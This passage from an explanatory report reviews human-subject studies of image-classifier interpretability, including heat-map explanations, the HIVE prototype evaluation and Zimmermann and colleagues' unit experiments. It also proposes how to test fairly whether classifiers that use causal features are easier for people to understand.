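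That weakens the evidence from earlier studies, which offered selected pictures with highlighted noses and heads as a sign of interpretability. It doesn't settle whether people understand causal features better, because these maps came from classifiers trained in the ordinary way. A classifier that used only the bird might produce maps that were more informative and better placed.

People still liked the explanations. They said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they learned how they had scored. If a study only asked people how well they understood a causal classifier, their answers would therefore be weak evidence that they understood it.

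*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how HIVE tested prototypes. It argues that fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by category, which many of these classifiers do not do. The low scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may partly reflect those changes. This criticism applies less to the results for the two kinds of heat map.

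### Guessing what excites a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand single *units*, the internal detectors that make up a network. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. These examples were either photographs or synthetic pictures that a program had adjusted to activate the unit as much as possible. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

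The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks. When the examples were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants were no more accurate for larger networks or for networks trained on larger datasets.

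Zimmermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training. Participants did significantly better on the adversarially trained, or robust, version when the examples were synthetic, which fits the earlier finding that people recognise more of the artificial images made from robust networks. Photographs were still much more helpful than synthetic images for both versions. Robust training therefore seems to make synthetic images more useful as explanations, more than it makes the units themselves easier to understand.

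Another comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim about causal features. They considered whether some networks make more human-like decisions because they rely on features that are not spurious, which might also make their units easier to interpret. They ranked the networks by how closely their decisions matched human ones and found no sign that the more human-like networks had more interpretable units. The evidence is thin, because there were only nine networks and human-like decisions are an indirect sign of which features a network uses. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers stated something like the hypothesis and checked it against people's performance.

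People also understood the units less well than the 80% accuracy suggests. At first, the two new photographs had the most extreme activations in the whole collection. In a harder version for two of the networks, the researchers instead drew them from the 99th percentile of activation, which was only slightly less extreme and still far from typical. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell nearly to chance when they were synthetic. Participants could recognise what activated a unit most but had little idea how it behaved in general.

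### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments gave people two image classifiers that differed only in whether their features were causal or merely predictive, and such a comparison is hard to design fairly. Adebayo and colleagues came close with their dog-breed classifiers, but they asked people whether they would recommend each classifier, rather than asking them to predict its output.

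People can predict an accurate classifier's answers without understanding it, which is part of the difficulty. In the earlier example of 100 dogs and 100 cats, 90 of the dogs and 10 of the cats are on grass. One classifier uses only noses and makes no mistakes, and another uses only grass. A participant who knows nothing about either classifier could predict each answer by naming the animal in the picture. In the table, the mismatched pictures are the dogs in snow and the cats on grass.

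| Classifier | Predicted correctly, all 200 pictures | Predicted correctly, mismatched pictures | After a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only noses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses only grass | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The nose classifier looks easier to understand if researchers compare scores without an explanation, even though the participant has learned nothing about how it works. The grass classifier looks much easier if they compare how much the explanation helped. To avoid both errors, researchers would need pictures on which naming the animal predicts the two classifiers' outputs equally poorly. For the nose classifier, they could use pictures of dogs with hidden noses, provided that it fails on them.

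The two classifiers would also need the same number of features, since a shorter list is easier to follow. The features would have to be equally familiar too, since everyone knows what a nose is but few people could identify the blur of a particular camera. Noses and lawns are both familiar, but comparing them would mix up causation with location, because the nose is on the dog and the lawn is in the background. A nose and a collar would be a better pair, since both are familiar and both are on the dog.

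Researchers could remove most of these differences by using invented animals like the Roobans. They could show two groups the same pictures, classifier and explanation of its rule. They would tell one group that the feature in the rule produces the animal's other traits, and tell the other that it appears in the pictures only because of where the photographers worked. If the first group predicted the classifier's answers better, believing the feature is causal would have helped them. The materials would need careful wording, because a single word changed the ratings so much in Marsh and Ahn's experiment. The test would also be worth repeating with familiar animals, since the results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that causal information might have the opposite effect there.

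Such a study can be inexpensive. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a distinction study of Grad-CAM with 50 participants, and say the main obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design the task.
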